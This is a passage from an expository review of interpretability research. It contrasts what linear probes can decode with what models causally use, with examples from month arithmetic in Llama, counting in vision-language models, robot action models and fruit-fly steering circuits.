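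The late appearance is weak evidence against rotation because the probes searched only the five directions in which the states varied most. A circle could exist at layer 18 in other directions. In Mistral, Engels and colleagues saw no obvious answer circle in the main directions and found one only after subtracting what the two inputs explained.

### Patching a month problem into a sum

A stronger test is to patch the layer 18 state from "six months after August" into a plain sum. If the state encodes 14, the model should answer 14 whatever the sum is. If the model instead adds months by rotation, the state would not distinguish 14 from 2 or 26, because all three lie at the same point on a circle of twelve.

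The researchers patched the answer subspaces for months and addition together. The model gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases and never answered with a month. It also gave different numbers for problems with the same answer but different sums, such as 9 and 21, which both lead to September.

The same patch can show where an error arises. Twenty months after October is June, and the intermediate sum is 30. On month problems the model had answered incorrectly, the patch still revealed the correct sum in 63% of interventions. That is close to the rate for all month problems, so many of the errors probably occur when the model converts the sum to a month.

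Patches in the other direction also worked. Moving the state from 6 + 8 into any question about months should produce February. For months, these patches were about as accurate as the unpatched model and, like the model, became less reliable for larger sums. Accuracy was at least 40% for all three cyclic tasks.

Patching "six months after August" into a sum raised the probability of 114 as well as 14, and sometimes made 114 more likely than 14. The 60% figure counts these cases as successes. The researchers suggest that the model never needs to represent the hundreds when it works with months. This fits the periods they found for sums, which were 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. All of these divide 100, so 14 and 114 occupy the same point on every circle. Something else must normally separate the two numbers, and the patch may not carry it over, but nobody has tested this explanation.

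The results for weekdays are harder to interpret. The patching results made sense only if Monday was 5, but a later steering experiment worked best with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. The researchers chose both numberings to fit the results and say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. Months are better evidence because January is 1 throughout.

### Steering months with probes for sums

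The patches show that month problems and sums share a code, but not what the code looks like. The researchers trained probes for the sine and cosine of a sum on plain addition only, then applied them to month problems at layer 18. The states formed circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10.

They then used the probes to change the sum. For "four months after March", the sum is 7 and the answer is July. Setting it to 6 should give June. For each period *T* and target sum *n′*, they moved the state to new coordinates on the circle:

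$$10\,r\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n'}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n'}{T}\right)$$

Here *r* is the state's original distance from the centre. Averaged over all prompts, the probability moved to the intended month. This is good evidence that the directions matter, because the probes had never been trained on months.

The factor of 10 is a serious weakness, because it pushes the state far outside the circle where the model's own states lie. The average also hides a lot of variation. Steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an article from Goodfire, the AI company whose researchers worked on the study, presents the steering as experimental confirmation. In a footnote, it acknowledges that the steering strength is unnatural and calls the account "compelling, but incomplete".

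It is also unclear how the model encodes the tens digit. The researchers steered months on circles with periods up to 50, but the answer subspace for months overlapped substantially only with circles of period 10 or less. Those circles give only the last digit, which is the same for 4 (April) and 14 (February). The model must encode the difference somehow, perhaps in a form that the probes for addition match poorly.

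### Twenty-eight neurons

The researchers next looked for the neurons that compute the sum. In Llama's MLPs, each neuron multiplies two quantities that it reads from the state *h*, then writes the result along a fixed direction:

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot h)\,(u \cdot h)\,d$$

The vectors *g* and *u* determine what the neuron reads, and *d* is the direction it writes in. SiLU is a smooth function that stays near zero for very negative inputs and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged.

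Multiplication is useful for adding angles, because the cosine of a sum depends on products:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

In some neurons, *g* did respond to one input and *u* to the other. In one, *g* responded to hours that were multiples of 5, such as 15:00, and *u* responded to offsets one above a multiple of 5, such as 6 and 11. By the researchers' criterion, 17 neurons split the inputs this way for 24-hour times. None did for plain addition, so the same neurons may not combine the inputs in exactly the same way in every task.

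To choose the neurons, the researchers measured how much of each neuron's writing direction lay in the answer subspace for addition. Twenty-eight neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP, exceeded a cut-off the researchers had picked by eye. The same cut-off selected 16 neurons for months and 15 for weekdays, all among the 28.

The neurons fall into groups by period. For example, the activations of neurons in the period 5 group rise and fall every five steps as the sum increases. These neurons write to the circle with period 5, and their contributions add up to a vector that points roughly to the correct position on it. When the researchers silenced only the two neurons that handle odd and even sums, probability moved from the correct month to its neighbours.

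They also silenced all 28 and, separately, everything in that layer's MLP except the 28. The cyclic results below are for offsets within one cycle.

| Task | Normal accuracy | 28 silenced | Only the 28 kept | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| 24-hour times | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |
| Plain addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |

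The 28 neurons account for most of this MLP's contribution to these tasks. But accuracy stays well above chance without them, so the model can reach some answers in other ways. Keeping only the 28 hurt accuracy mainly on sums of two large numbers, which suggests that the cut-off missed some neurons with long periods.

The model's accuracy also depends on the wording. It got only 51% right when the question was about a birthday and 19% when it was about a pregnancy. Silencing the 28 neurons lowered these scores to 34% and 13%, so the neurons matter for other wordings too.

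### Turning 14 into February

The researchers did not analyse how the model converts the sum to a month. This is a large gap, because their patches suggest that many errors occur at that step.

A follow-up by Todd and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, is consistent with that. They extended the month problems to sums of up to 96, where the original model was 36.3% accurate. They trained added weights to bring the codes for the starting month and the offset at layer 18 closer to ideal circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20. The training used sums up to 24 and did not score the model's answers, but accuracy over the full range rose to 73.3%. Ordinary training on the correct answers gave 71.9%.

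But copying only the improved circles into the original model gave 37.3%, hardly better than before. Copying the 16 directions most changed by training recovered most of the gain. As with the character count, training on the shape improved the model mainly through changes outside the shape. Cleaner inputs probably wouldn't help much if the original model often computes the right sum and then outputs the wrong month.

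By layer 28, the answers lie on a loop in calendar order. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved states along this loop, and the model's answer passed through the months in between. When they moved states in a straight line instead, probability jumped between months that weren't neighbours. This late loop therefore affects the output, but the model has already done the addition by then.

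### What the circle of months is for

The earlier interventions by Engels and colleagues are compatible with ordinary addition. Moving the point for August to the point for May changes which month the later layers receive. Those layers could then convert May to 5 and add 6, and the answer would change in the same way as if the model had rotated the circle. The experiment shows that the model uses the circle to identify the month, but not that it rotates the circle to add.

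A circle can also form for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that how often two months appear together in text depends only on the interval between them. They prove that this regularity produces a circle in models that learn word vectors from such statistics. The circle remained even after they removed every sentence in which two months appeared together.

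The points between neighbouring positions may not mean anything either. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" shifted Mistral's state slightly towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the weekday circle in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved the states by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved the states about as much as clock times did. Moving a state along the circle barely changed the hour that the model predicted. When they moved an early state steadily around the circle, the model's output changed in steps, with little change near each day. These results weaken the case that the circle represents continuous time, but they don't rule out rotation, because a model could still add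 whole days by jumping between seven points.

We can therefore use the shape of a code at one stage to form hypotheses about the next computation, but patching between tasks is a better way to test them. Kantamneni and Tegmark found number circles in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, but this doesn't show that those models use them to add months. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues studied only Llama-3.1-8B, and only questions that count forwards, not ones such as "What month is four months before July?"

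## When what can be read is not what is used

Llama encodes the months in a clear circle, but it seems to add them as ordinary numbers. Other studies have found larger mismatches, in which a probe reads information the network doesn't use or misses information it does use.

### Readable but unused

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to find one digit of a number in another base. Each problem gives a number *N*, a base *B* and a digit position *D*, which counts from the right and starts at 0. The answer is

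$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

where the brackets mean rounding down and "mod *B*" means the remainder after dividing by *B*. For example, 255 is 15 × 16 + 15, so in base 16 its digits at positions 0 and 1 are both 15. Its digit at position 2 is 0.

A network could follow the formula step by step. For position 1, it would compute 16¹ = 16, divide 255 by 16 to get about 15.94, round down to 15, and take the remainder after dividing by 16, which is again 15.

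Three ten-layer networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of number and base that were not in their training data. Linear probes found every step of the formula. At the token for *D*, which comes after *N* and *B* in the prompt, the R² for $B^D$ was 1.00 at layer 0. The R² for the quotient, before or after rounding, reached 0.96 at layer 2. The R² for the answer peaked at 0.94 in the last layer, at one of the output tokens.

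The probes could also decode much of the same information from untrained copies of the networks, in some cases nearly as well, so these results don't necessarily show a calculation in progress. Probes on the raw inputs *N*, *B* and *D* had an R² of only 0.25 to 0.50, so random weights evidently mix the inputs in ways that make the information easier to decode linearly. The choice of test data may also have raised the scores. The data contained only ten bases, and Darade and Thorat split the examples at random, so a probe could score well by recognising each pair of *B* and *D*.

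**Patching one route.** Darade and Thorat wanted to find out what the output tokens take from the *D* token. At every layer, they replaced the keys and values that the output tokens read at *D* with those from another problem, the donor, and left the *D* token's own state unchanged.

Suppose the original problem has *N* = 255, *B* = 16 and *D* = 1, and the donor is the same except that *N* = 300. If the output tokens receive the rounded quotient by this route, the patch changes that quotient from 15 to 18, so the answer should change from 15 to 2. If they receive only the digit position, the answer should stay at 15.

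| Donor differs in | Network keeps the original answer | Network gives the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | 100% | 0% |
| *B* | 100% | 0% |
| *D* | 0% | 99.84% |

The output tokens therefore use this route only for the digit position, even though a probe can read the quotient from the same token.

An ablation showed that most of this transfer happens in layer 1. Blocking the output tokens from attending to the *D* token in layers 2 to 9 left accuracy at 91%, but blocking layer 1 as well reduced it to 35%. The quotient was already readable by then, so the timing alone would not have ruled it out.

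Darade and Thorat tested only this route with donors. They also searched for smaller sets of attention links that would still let the networks do the task. With about 28% of the links between token positions, the networks were 93.4% accurate. In these sets, *N*, *B* and *D* reached the output tokens by mostly separate routes. They did not work out how the output tokens combine the three, so the networks may still compute the quotient there.

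They suggest that an unused quotient might appear at the *D* token because a transformer applies the same weights at every token position. A computation that helps the output tokens may therefore also run at other positions, where nothing uses the result.

A variable that doesn't matter at one stage may have mattered at an earlier one. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). To predict a closing bracket, a model needs to know the type of the most recent bracket still open, but not the depth, which is the number of open brackets.

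A linear probe could read the depth in four difficult versions of the task, with an R² of 0.71 to 0.89, but removing the probe's direction from the state did not reduce accuracy. Blocking attention from the closing position to the matching opening bracket reduced accuracy by 96.7 percentage points, while blocking a random link reduced it by 1.4 points.

The researchers drew the same conclusion about the distance between brackets. Removing eight directions that their distance probe used lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, while removing eight random directions lowered it by 48.5. But the distance was hardly readable to begin with. The probe's predictions had a correlation of only 0.35 with the true distances, and its R² was negative.

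The probes read the state after the last layer, when attention has already found the matching bracket. In an appendix, Sharma and colleagues removed the probe's directions from the second layer's queries and keys instead. The share of attention on the correct bracket, normally close to 1, fell by 0.78 to 0.89. The model may therefore use this information to find the bracket but not afterwards. They did not report the same test with random directions, so removing any directions may cause some of the drop.

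### Used but hard to read

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* describes a vision transformer that counts the 1 to 10 black shapes in an image. The model splits the image into square patches, with one token per patch. It takes its answer from an extra token called CLS, short for classification.

The experiment used pairs of images that differed only in the number of shapes. For example, one image contained shapes A and B and the other contained only A. Copying the token for A from the first image into the second should have no effect if the token describes only its own patch, since A looks the same in both. In the middle layers, however, it changed the answer from 1 to 2. Copying in the other direction changed the answer from 2 to 1.

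| Token | Linear probe for the total count | Copying the token |
|---|---|---|
| Shape, middle layers | Accuracy rising but still limited | Changes the answer |
| Shape, final layers | Over 90% accurate | No effect |
| CLS, middle layers | Reaches about 90% | No effect |
| CLS, final layers | Still accurate | Changes the answer |

The researchers tentatively suggest that attention is still moving information from the shapes to CLS in the middle layers, so information that arrives after a patch to CLS can outweigh the patch. In their account, this transfer is over by the final layers, and the model no longer uses the shape tokens.

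The mismatch in the middle layers may be smaller than it looks. The patch only had to change a 1 to a 2, while the probe had to distinguish ten counts. The probe also read one token at a time, and several tokens may carry the count together. In a test that fits this explanation, copying one shape's token from an image of three shapes into an image of that shape alone raised the answer to 2, not 3. The evidence is also limited to one network, 1,000 artificial images and 20 patched pairs.

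A state can also seem unreadable because the probe tests for the wrong variable. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied function vectors, which can make a language model perform a task without being given any examples. To make one for naming capital cities, Nadaf averaged the model's states at the last token of prompts with correct examples, then subtracted the average for prompts without examples. Adding this vector to the model's state on a new prompt about a country should make the model name the country's capital.

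Nadaf compared the vectors' success on 12 tasks in six models with that of the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to earlier states. The lens succeeded if the correct answer was among its ten most likely tokens. Nadaf counted a task as steerable if the vectors succeeded more than 10% of the time, and as readable if the lens did.

| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
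| **Lens reads the answer** | 58 | 3 |
| **Lens does not read the answer** | 10 | 1 |

In most of the disagreements, steering worked but the answer was not readable, the opposite of what Nadaf had expected. For capital cities in Llama-3.1-8B, adding the vector at layer 4 gave up to 88% correct answers, but the lens decoded the answer for at most 5.6% of the countries at any layer.

A more flexible probe, an MLP, explained part of the gap. It could read the answer in five of the ten cases, and Nadaf used control tasks to check that it had not just memorised labels. When the task was naming the colours of objects, the MLP seemed to succeed on every model, but it did just as well with shuffled labels because there were only a few common colours to guess from.

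The five remaining cases are weaker evidence than they may seem, because the lens and the probe tested for the answer, such as "Paris", in runs without the vector. The vector probably carries the instruction to name a capital, and later layers apply that instruction to the country. A better test would be to probe for which task the model is doing. When Nadaf translated the vectors themselves into tokens, even very effective ones produced mostly unrelated fragments, as expected if the vectors do not contain the answers.

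The two measures also define success differently. Steering counted as a success if the answer appeared anywhere in the next few tokens, usually up to five, but the lens checked only the next token. In Llama, the lens found the capital in at most 7.8% of cases, even in runs with the vector. At the last layer the lens is the model's own prediction, so the model may often have written another token before the name of the city.

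### Right inside, wrong in the answer

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, often miscount even a few simple objects. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models encode the correct count even when they give the wrong one. They showed four models images of one to nine objects and trained probes at every layer to predict three variables: the true count, the model's answer, and whether that answer was wrong.

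A probe that predicted the count as a single magnitude did poorly, especially in later layers. Logistic, circular and MLP probes usually scored above 80% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Probe performance peaked in earlier layers for the true count than for the model's answer. This suggests the answer diverges from the count late in the model, although separate probes can't show that one turns into the other.

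The researchers then applied SVCCA to the probes' weights, instead of the activations, to compare the directions used by probes for the true count and probes for the model's answer. Circular and MLP probes for the two variables used almost perpendicular directions, while linear probes overlapped more. A low SVCCA score is hard to interpret by itself, because two MLP probes trained on the same labels can also learn quite different weights.

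**Steering towards the true count.** The next test changed the state of one model, InternVL2-1B. If $w_c$ is the logistic probe's list of weights for count *c*, *y* is the true count and $\hat y$ is the model's answer, the steering direction is

$$d = \frac{w_y - w_{\hat y}}{\lVert w_y - w_{\hat y}\rVert}$$

On images with varied colours and shapes, pushing the state in this direction raised accuracy from about 27% to 46%. Random directions had no effect or lowered accuracy, so the probe's directions can influence the answer. But the researchers had to supply the true count to calculate *d*, so the improvement does not show that the model already had that count. Even with the right answer as the target, more than half of the answers were still wrong.

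A different method raised accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points without changing the model's states. When a probe flagged an answer as probably wrong, the researchers told the model that its answer was definitely wrong and asked again. The table compares this with asking again about every image, or about a random set the same size as the flagged set. All the results are for images with varied colours and shapes.

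| | InternVL2-1B | InternVL2-4B |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 26.5% | 34.6% |
| Asking again about every image | 23.5% | 50.9% |
| Asking again about random images | 24.0% | 45.7% |
| Asking again when the probe flags an error | 31.8% | 50.2% |

For InternVL2-4B, most of the gain came from simply asking again, since doing so with randomly chosen images added 11 points. Using the probe to choose the images added another 4.5 points. The probe mattered more for the smaller model, because asking again with randomly chosen images lowered its accuracy. The average gain across all models and datasets was 5.3 points.

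An error detector can be useful without determining the correct count. For example, it could learn to flag images with many objects if the model tends to fail on those.

Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, argue that counting errors arise when models turn a quantity into a number word. They trained a small model to count characters in text up to 99, but to count black stones on a Go board only up to 49. It was perfect on boards with up to 49 stones and almost always wrong beyond that. It still counted text correctly up to 99, so it could produce the number words it needed.

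To test whether the model encoded the extra stones, the researchers trained a linear probe to detect a black stone at each position. When they added up the detections, the total matched the true count on boards with up to 120 stones. Because the researchers did the adding, this "hidden number" shows that the model encodes each stone, but not that it encodes their total.

Two other tests give more evidence of what the model itself can do. On boards it could count, hiding the tokens for one to three stones from attention almost always lowered its answer by exactly the number hidden, so it does use those tokens. It could also judge whether a board and a text contained the same number of items, with accuracy usually above 70% for 50 to 99 stones, compared with 50% for guessing. It must therefore combine the stones into some measure of quantity, though perhaps not a precise one.

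Pang and colleagues found a similar gap in Qwen3-VL-32B, a much larger model. It often made mistakes above about five stones, but probes could still detect the stones with over 99% accuracy in its first 40 language layers. The two models made different kinds of mistakes, though, so the same explanation may not fit both. The small model often answered 49, the largest count in its visual training, while Qwen's answers were scattered widely around the true count.

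Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, question evidence from probes on such simple images because a linear probe can count the objects with over 99% accuracy before the model has processed the image. High accuracy from a probe deep in the model may therefore reflect information that was already in the image.

They used patching instead. For 100 pairs of images with different numbers of dots, they copied the activations for groups of tokens from one run of Qwen2.5-VL-7B into another and checked whether the answer changed to match the first run. Before layer 15, the image tokens controlled the answer. From layers 15 to 22, control shifted to the last token of the prompt. By layers 27 and 28, the logit lens ranked the correct number first.

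Che and colleagues also plotted the model's states in two dimensions. The states for up to four dots formed separate groups, but those for larger numbers increasingly overlapped. This suggests the count is already imprecise before the model chooses a number word. The plot is only weak evidence, because groups that overlap in two dimensions may be separate in the full space.

Another of their probes read the average of all the object tokens. Its accuracy was low in early layers and rose sharply between layers 15 and 23. If every dot had the same state, the average would be the same for three dots as for seven. The rise therefore suggests that information about the total reaches the individual object tokens, as it seemed to in the smaller vision transformer.

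These studies don't settle where in a model counting errors arise. Pang and colleagues show that a model can see objects it fails to count, but it could see them and still encode their total imprecisely. Che and colleagues used patching to locate where the count is transferred, but did not test whether errors arise there. One test would be to take images that a model miscounts and, one layer at a time, patch in the state for the true count from similar images that it counts correctly. By the first layer at which this no longer corrects the answer, the error would already have passed to another part of the model.

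### Wrong answers without lost information

When a probe is right and the model is wrong, it is tempting to conclude that the model lost the information on the way to its output. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, give a simple counterexample. Suppose the correct answer *Z* is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the model's last state is *R* = *Z*, and the scores for the two answers are

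$$S = (0,\ Z - 2)$$

| Correct answer | State | Score for 0 | Score for 1 | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The model always answers 0, so it is wrong half the time, while a probe on the state is always right. The scores also contain the correct answer, because the second score is −2 in one case and −1 in the other. The model loses the information only at the final step, when it picks the higher score.

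The amount of information lost between the state and the scores is

$$I(Z;R \mid S) = H(Z \mid S) - H(Z \mid R)$$

where *H* is the remaining uncertainty about *Z*. In the example, both terms on the right are 0, so the loss is 0. To test for a real loss, a researcher should train one probe on the state and another on the scores, then compare them on the same wrong answers. Comparing a probe with the model's answer is not enough.

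Ravulapalli and Chadha tried this on Pythia-1.4B. Each prompt assigned tasks to six people or things and then asked for one of the assignments. On the 193 questions that the fully trained model got wrong, a probe on the last state was right 14.0% of the time and a probe on the scores was right 18.1% of the time. The two probes' average log losses were almost the same.

This does not rule out a loss of information. Guessing among the six tasks in the prompt would be right 16.7% of the time, so neither probe read the assignments well. The researchers trained the probes on only 20 examples per possible task and tested them on a new wording. In a separate experiment on the same model, a probe at a layer chosen in advance found the correct assignment in 95.3% of the cases the model got wrong. The information was therefore present earlier in the model, but the comparison at the end was too weak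 to show whether it reached the scores.

The same test would be useful for the models that miscount. Fedzechkina and colleagues could roughly read the number of objects in a picture from several hundred token scores, so a model that gives the wrong count may still have the right count encoded in its scores.

### What to test next

Whether a variable is readable depends on the kind of probe, and whether it is used depends on the stage, route and output being tested. The next experiment should vary whichever of these most likely caused the result.

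| | Changing it changes the output as predicted | Changing it has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| **A probe reads it** | *Example:* the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku.<br>*Next:* set it to several new values, including ones that should not change the answer, and check each prediction. Repeat on new kinds of input. | *Example:* the quotient at the *D* token, along the route to the output.<br>*Next:* patch earlier stages and other routes, and change all copies at once in case of backups. Probe an untrained network. |
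| **No probe reads it** | *Example:* the total count in a shape's token in the middle layers of the vision transformer. The patch changes the whole token, so the cause may be another variable.<br>*Next:* probe several tokens together and try more flexible probes with controls. Patch smaller parts of the state, and probe for related variables. | *Example:* the second number in a sum, at tokens before the model has read it.<br>*Next:* confirm that the system can do the task, and test the probe on artificial states that contain the variable. Then try other stages or another hypothesis. |

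## From sensor to movement in robots and animals

In most of the examples so far, the output is a word or a number. The output of a robot or an animal is movement, which changes the body's position and therefore what it senses next. Researchers use the same probes and interventions on robots and animals. In the fruit fly, they have followed one variable through most of the stages from an internal compass to a turn.

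### How a robot model turns images into movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images, a written instruction and often the robot's current position, and outputs motor commands. An encoder turns each image into tokens, and a pretrained language model, called the backbone, processes them together with the instruction.

*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways these models turn the backbone's output into movement. In models such as OpenVLA, the backbone outputs movements one token at a time, as it would words. Models such as π0.5 add a smaller transformer, called an action expert, which takes information from the backbone's layers through attention.

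The action expert starts with random numbers and adjusts them in several steps until they form a short series of movements. In training, it receives mixtures of random numbers $x_0$ and a demonstrated movement $x_1$:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

It learns to predict the difference $x_1 - x_0$. If the random number is −2 and the demonstrated movement is 8, the halfway mixture is 3 and the correct prediction is 10. Adding a tenth of that prediction at each of ten steps leads from −2 to 8.

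### Which object, and where to reach

To pick up an apple, a robot needs to know which object the instruction names and where that object is. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) traced both kinds of information through three VLAs, π0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot. The hypothesised algorithm has three variables: the layout *V*, which gives the location of each object, the requested object *S*, and the target location

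$$G = V(S)$$

When an apple is on the left, a banana is on the right, and the instruction is "Pick up the apple", the robot reaches left. The researchers patched in activations from a second run and compared the new movement with the movement each variable would predict.

| Comparison | Second run | If the patch carries the layout | If it carries the requested object | If it carries the target location |
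|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Objects swapped, "Pick up the banana" | Right | Right | Left |
| B | Same layout, "Pick up the banana" | Left | Right | Right |
| C | Objects swapped, "Pick up the apple" | Right | Left | Right |

None of the comparisons separates all three variables, but each variable has its own pattern across them. The researchers scored each patch by how far it moved the planned path $\tau$ towards the path for the other object in the original scene:

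$$E = \frac{(\tau_{\text{patch}}-\tau_{\text{original}})\cdot(\tau_{\text{other}}-\tau_{\text{original}})}{\lVert\tau_{\text{other}}-\tau_{\text{original}}\rVert^2}$$

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect in that direction, and 1 means the robot would reach for the other object. Scores for patches inside the backbone were averages over 416 patches from 13 pairs of household objects.

In the early layers, patching image tokens changed the target in A and C, as expected if these tokens carry the layout. Patching the noun changed the target in A and B, so the noun carries the requested object. For example, patching in the noun "banana" from a scene with the banana on the left sent the arm right, to the banana's position in the original scene.

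Text tokens in later layers matched the third pattern. Patching them changed the target in B and C but had little effect in A, so they carry the target location. The two instructions in C are identical, so the difference in these tokens must have come from the images. In MolmoAct2, the information was spread over several tokens. At layer 18, patching only the noun, a full stop and two uses of "the" produced 89% of the effect of patching all the text.

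The backbone's design affects where this information can go. In MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot, image tokens come before the instruction and cannot attend to it, so patching them in B had no effect. In π0.5, image tokens can attend to the instruction, and patching them in the middle layers changed the target in B, even though both runs had the same images.

The researchers then left the backbone unchanged and patched only the information that each of its layers passes to the action expert. MolmoBot has 36 of these connections. Patching the one at layer 24 produced more than half of the full shift, and patching three neighbouring connections produced nearly 70%. Patching the best three connections produced over 70% of the full shift in π0.5 and over 40% in MolmoAct2.

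These scores are averages for B and C. In A, every connection and group of three scored within 0.022 of 0, which suggests that the action expert receives the target location. It could instead receive the layout and the requested object and combine them itself, because replacing both in A also leaves the target on the left. The researchers tested this by patching the image tokens, the noun and all the text separately at the same layers, and again found almost no effect in A. It is therefore unlikely that the image tokens still supply the layout while the noun supplies the object. The same text tokens could still hold both, since patching all the text would then replace both at once.

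To test whether a robot could work with so few connections, the researchers trained a version of MolmoBot whose action expert read only layers 23 to 25. It succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 simulated attempts, compared with 46.9% for the original, and used a third less computation. When they adapted the original model to read a single layer, it succeeded 44.5% of the time with layer 24 but only 17.8% with layer 12.

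These results show that a few layers can supply what the action expert needs, but a model can learn new routes during training. In the original models, patching every connection except the strongest three still noticeably shifted the movement. All the patches were made at the start of an attempt, with only two possible targets. Later stages such as grasping may need other information, although the reduced models did complete whole tasks. The "location" could be a coordinate or a plan for a particular movement.

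### Reading and steering a robot's state

Buurmeijer and colleagues trained linear probes on four vision-language-action models (VLAs) and could read the position of the robot's hand with an R² of 0.81 to 1.00. Scores for the next movement were lower. The high scores for position are unsurprising in models that receive the robot's position as an input, but OpenVLA has to infer the position from a single image.

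They then steered π0.5 by adding the smallest vector that would bring a probe's prediction into a chosen range. When a real robot picked up a mug of coffee, this raised its use of the handle from 14% to 74% of attempts. Changing the instruction raised it only to 46%.

A probe's direction can be a poor choice for steering, as in the invented example with noise. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested this on a version of OpenVLA that was putting mugs on plates. They pushed the state by the same amount in each direction and measured the height of the white mug after one short series of movements.

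| Direction of the push | Change in the mug's height |
|---|---|
| Probe for the mug's current height | −2.2 mm |
| Probe for how the planned movement will change its height | +2.1 mm |
| The second probe, combined with the action module's response to changes in the state | +12.9 mm |

The last direction accounts for how the action module will use the changed state. To find it, the researchers calculated how each small change in the state would alter the planned movement, and how that would change the mug height predicted by the probe. In 138 of 140 test cases across seven quantities, pushing the state further in this direction steadily raised the chosen quantity.

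**Changes in the instruction.** A change in the state may also have little effect on the movement. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, altered the instructions for π0.5 and another VLA, GR00T N1.7. They used CKA to measure how much the action module's states changed, and patching to estimate how much those changes affected the predicted movements. In GR00T N1.7, naming an object that was not in the scene changed the states more than using a synonym did, but the two edits had about the same effect on the predicted movements. Part of the change in the states therefore seems not to affect the movement.

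The clearest mismatch was the reverse case, in which replacing "left" with "right" had some of the largest effects on GR00T N1.7's movements but barely changed the CKA score. CKA can miss a change in a few important directions in the model's internal representation. Wulff and Cangelosi measured how far each prediction was from the original demonstration, so the results show that direction words affect the movement but not that the robot would go the right way.

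Most effects were estimated from gradients instead of measured by patching each layer directly. These estimates correlated with direct patching at 0.95 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.09 in π0.5, so the results for GR00T N1.7 are more reliable.

### How a fly turns towards its goal

A fruit fly can walk in a straight line by keeping a distant object, such as the sun, at a constant angle. To correct its course, it has to compare two directions in the world, its heading and its goal, and turn left or right. Two studies from 2024 recorded and changed this comparison in the fly's brain.

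In both studies, the researchers held a fly in place on a floating ball and showed it a bright bar on a surrounding screen. When the fly turned on the ball, the bar moved as a fixed landmark would. The table lists the main stages.

| Quantity | Cells | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | EPG | Position of a "bump" of activity around a ring |
| Goal | FC2 | Position of a bump along a row of columns |
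| Match between heading and goal | PFL3 | Firing rates of 24 cells, each tuned to both angles |
| Direction to turn | Endings of the PFL3 cells | Total activity on the right minus total activity on the left |
| Turning speed | DNa02, which connects the brain to the leg circuits | Firing rate on the right minus firing rate on the left |

The code changes from directions in the world to directions relative to the body. Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, describe the firing rate of one PFL3 cell as

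$$f\big(\cos(H-H_{\text{pref}}) + d\,\cos(G-G_{\text{pref}})\big)$$

*H* is the heading and *G* is the goal, and the cell has a preferred value of each. The number *d* sets the relative strength of the goal signal, and *f* is a curve the researchers measured in real cells. This formula fitted the cells' average responses with an R² of 0.95.

The bend in the curve *f* is essential. If the cells simply added their inputs, the cosines would cancel over the whole population, and the total would be the same for every heading and goal. Suppose instead that *f* squares its input and that *d* is 1. Let angles increase to the right, and let *s* be the shift between a cell's preferred heading and its preferred goal, with opposite signs for cells that connect to the left and right. The average activity on each side is then

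$$R = 1 + \cos(H-G+s), \qquad L = 1 + \cos(H-G-s)$$

and the difference is

$$R - L = -2\,\sin s\,\sin(H-G)$$

*Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command* (Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues, 2024) uses a shift of 67.5 degrees in its model. If the fly faces 30 degrees to the left of its goal, *R* is 1.79 and *L* is 0.87, so it turns right. If it faces the goal, *R* and *L* are equal.

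A linear probe would find this signal only after the heading and goal are compared. If headings and goals are independent and evenly spread, no weighted sum of their sines and cosines can predict sin(*H* − *G*), so R² is 0. With the simplified PFL3 cells, the difference between the two sides gives sin(*H* − *G*) exactly.

#### Testing the circuit

When a fly walks steadily towards its goal, its heading and goal are almost the same, so a probe for one also predicts the other. Mussells Pires and colleagues separated them by suddenly moving the bar by 90 degrees. The EPG bump moved by about 90 degrees, while the FC2 bump stayed where it was on average. The fly then usually turned back to its earlier heading.

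They also used light to activate FC2 cells at two places about half the row apart, which should set goals in nearly opposite directions. The flies' headings differed by 166 degrees on average. Activating PFL3 cells on one side made flies turn to that side, while activating a similar cell type, PFL1, did not.

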